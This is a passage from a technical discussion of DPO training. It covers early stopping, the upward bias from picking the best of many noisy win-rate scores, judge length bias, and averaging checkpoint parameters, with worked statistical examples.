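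| Goal | Chosen afterwards by loss | Chosen afterwards by the goal itself | Patience with loss | Patience with the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.5 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Macro-F1 | 31.2 | 17.1 | 33.5 | 43.4 |
| Matthews correlation | 16.5 | 10.7 | 18.5 | 32.4 |

Measuring the goal itself worked better than validation loss for choosing a checkpoint after training, but worse for deciding when to stop. One likely reason is that accuracy and similar scores change in jumps. The patience rule counted a tie as no improvement, so a long plateau could end training before a later gain. The image network with the same training loss did not show this reversal, and measuring its accuracy directly left a much smaller shortfall than validation loss under both procedures.

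The absolute sizes of the shortfalls are probably overstated, because the best test result over thousands of epochs is partly luck, especially on the smallest datasets, where each test set had only about 100 examples. Apicella and colleagues warn against assuming that their findings apply to transformers or language tasks, which they did not test.

Any noisy measurement can still lead to stopping too soon. Suppose a DPO model's true win rate rises from 50% to 51% between two checks, and each check uses a different set of 500 prompts. The second measurement will be lower than the first about 38% of the time. In those cases, a rule with a patience of one check would end a run that was still improving.

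DPO runs often last only an epoch, so finishing the run and choosing a checkpoint afterwards usually wastes little computation. For longer runs, one could stop training at a generous KL limit, then use win rates to choose which saved checkpoint to keep. Apicella and colleagues suggest research on such rules, with separate functions for stopping and choosing.

### The best of many noisy scores

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is itself a form of optimisation, and the score is a proxy for quality. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is

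$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} = 0.0224,$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. Suppose all the checkpoints are equally good, with a true win rate of exactly 50%, and their measurement errors are independent and roughly normal. The highest score will still tend to look like progress.

| Number of checkpoints | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.6% |
| 10 | 53.4% |
| 20 | 54.2% |
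| 40 | 54.8% |

Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts means they share some of their errors, which reduces the inflation. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 52.4% on average instead of 53.4%.

Selection is still worthwhile if the checkpoints really differ. Suppose their true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are again independent. The measured scores then have a variance of $4 + 5 = 9$ and a standard deviation of 3 points, so the best of ten checkpoints scores about 4.6 points above the average. Only four-ninths of that lead, or 2.1 points, is real on average. The other 2.6 points are luck and will disappear in a new test. Gao and colleagues considered this case of independent noise for reward models, in which selection yields less than it appears to but does no harm on average.

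If the judge favours longer answers, its scores may keep rising after quality has peaked, and the developer will keep a checkpoint that has trained for too long. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models wrote increasingly long answers during training, although their true win rate stopped improving at some point. Using more prompts reduces the noise in the judge's scores but not this bias. The money would be better spent on a second judge with different weaknesses, or on some human comparisons.

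A developer can get an unbiased score by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and testing it once on another. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so averaging their scores can improve the choice itself. Averaging five reduces the standard error from 2.2 points to 1 point if the errors are independent, but it blurs a sharp peak. The developer can also screen all the checkpoints on a small number of prompts and then retest the best few on many more.

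Published comparisons can contain the same inflation. Barla and colleagues picked each method's best epoch on the same 805 prompts that they used to report its win rate. With standard errors of about 1.5 points, choosing the best of five equally good epochs would inflate the reported win rate by up to 1.7 points. This bias affects all the methods, so it is unlikely to explain PEPO's leads of 5.4 and 4.4 points over χPO. It may favour PEPO slightly, because a method whose win rate levels off has more epochs with similar win rates to choose from than one whose win rate peaks sharply. The standard errors cover only the variation between prompts, and all the large experiments used one random seed.

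### Averaging checkpoints

A developer can average the parameters of several checkpoints instead of choosing one. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals.

If the checkpoints are close together, the log-probabilities of responses change almost linearly with the parameters, so the averaged model's gap on each pair is approximately the average of the checkpoints' gaps. For example, averaging three checkpoints with gaps of 10, 20 and 30 nats on a pair gives a model with a gap of about 20. Averaging the later part of a run therefore acts somewhat like stopping earlier, and also cancels some of the random variation from individual batches. It can't remove an error that all the checkpoints share, such as a steady shift of probability to poor responses outside the training data.

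The reference model can be part of the average too. An equal average of the reference and a policy with a gap of 30 nats has a gap of about 15, if the linear approximation holds. This resembles mixing the two models' next-token scores, but only one model has to run to generate text. A developer would most want to average in the reference when the policy has moved far from it, but the approximation may fail for such a policy.

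The studies of DPO's win rate during training, by Rafailov, Barla, Shi and their colleagues, scored individual checkpoints, so their curves can't show whether an average of several checkpoints would beat the best single one. A developer can score an average as one more candidate, on the same prompts as the others. But trying many averages inflates the winning score, just as trying many checkpoints does.
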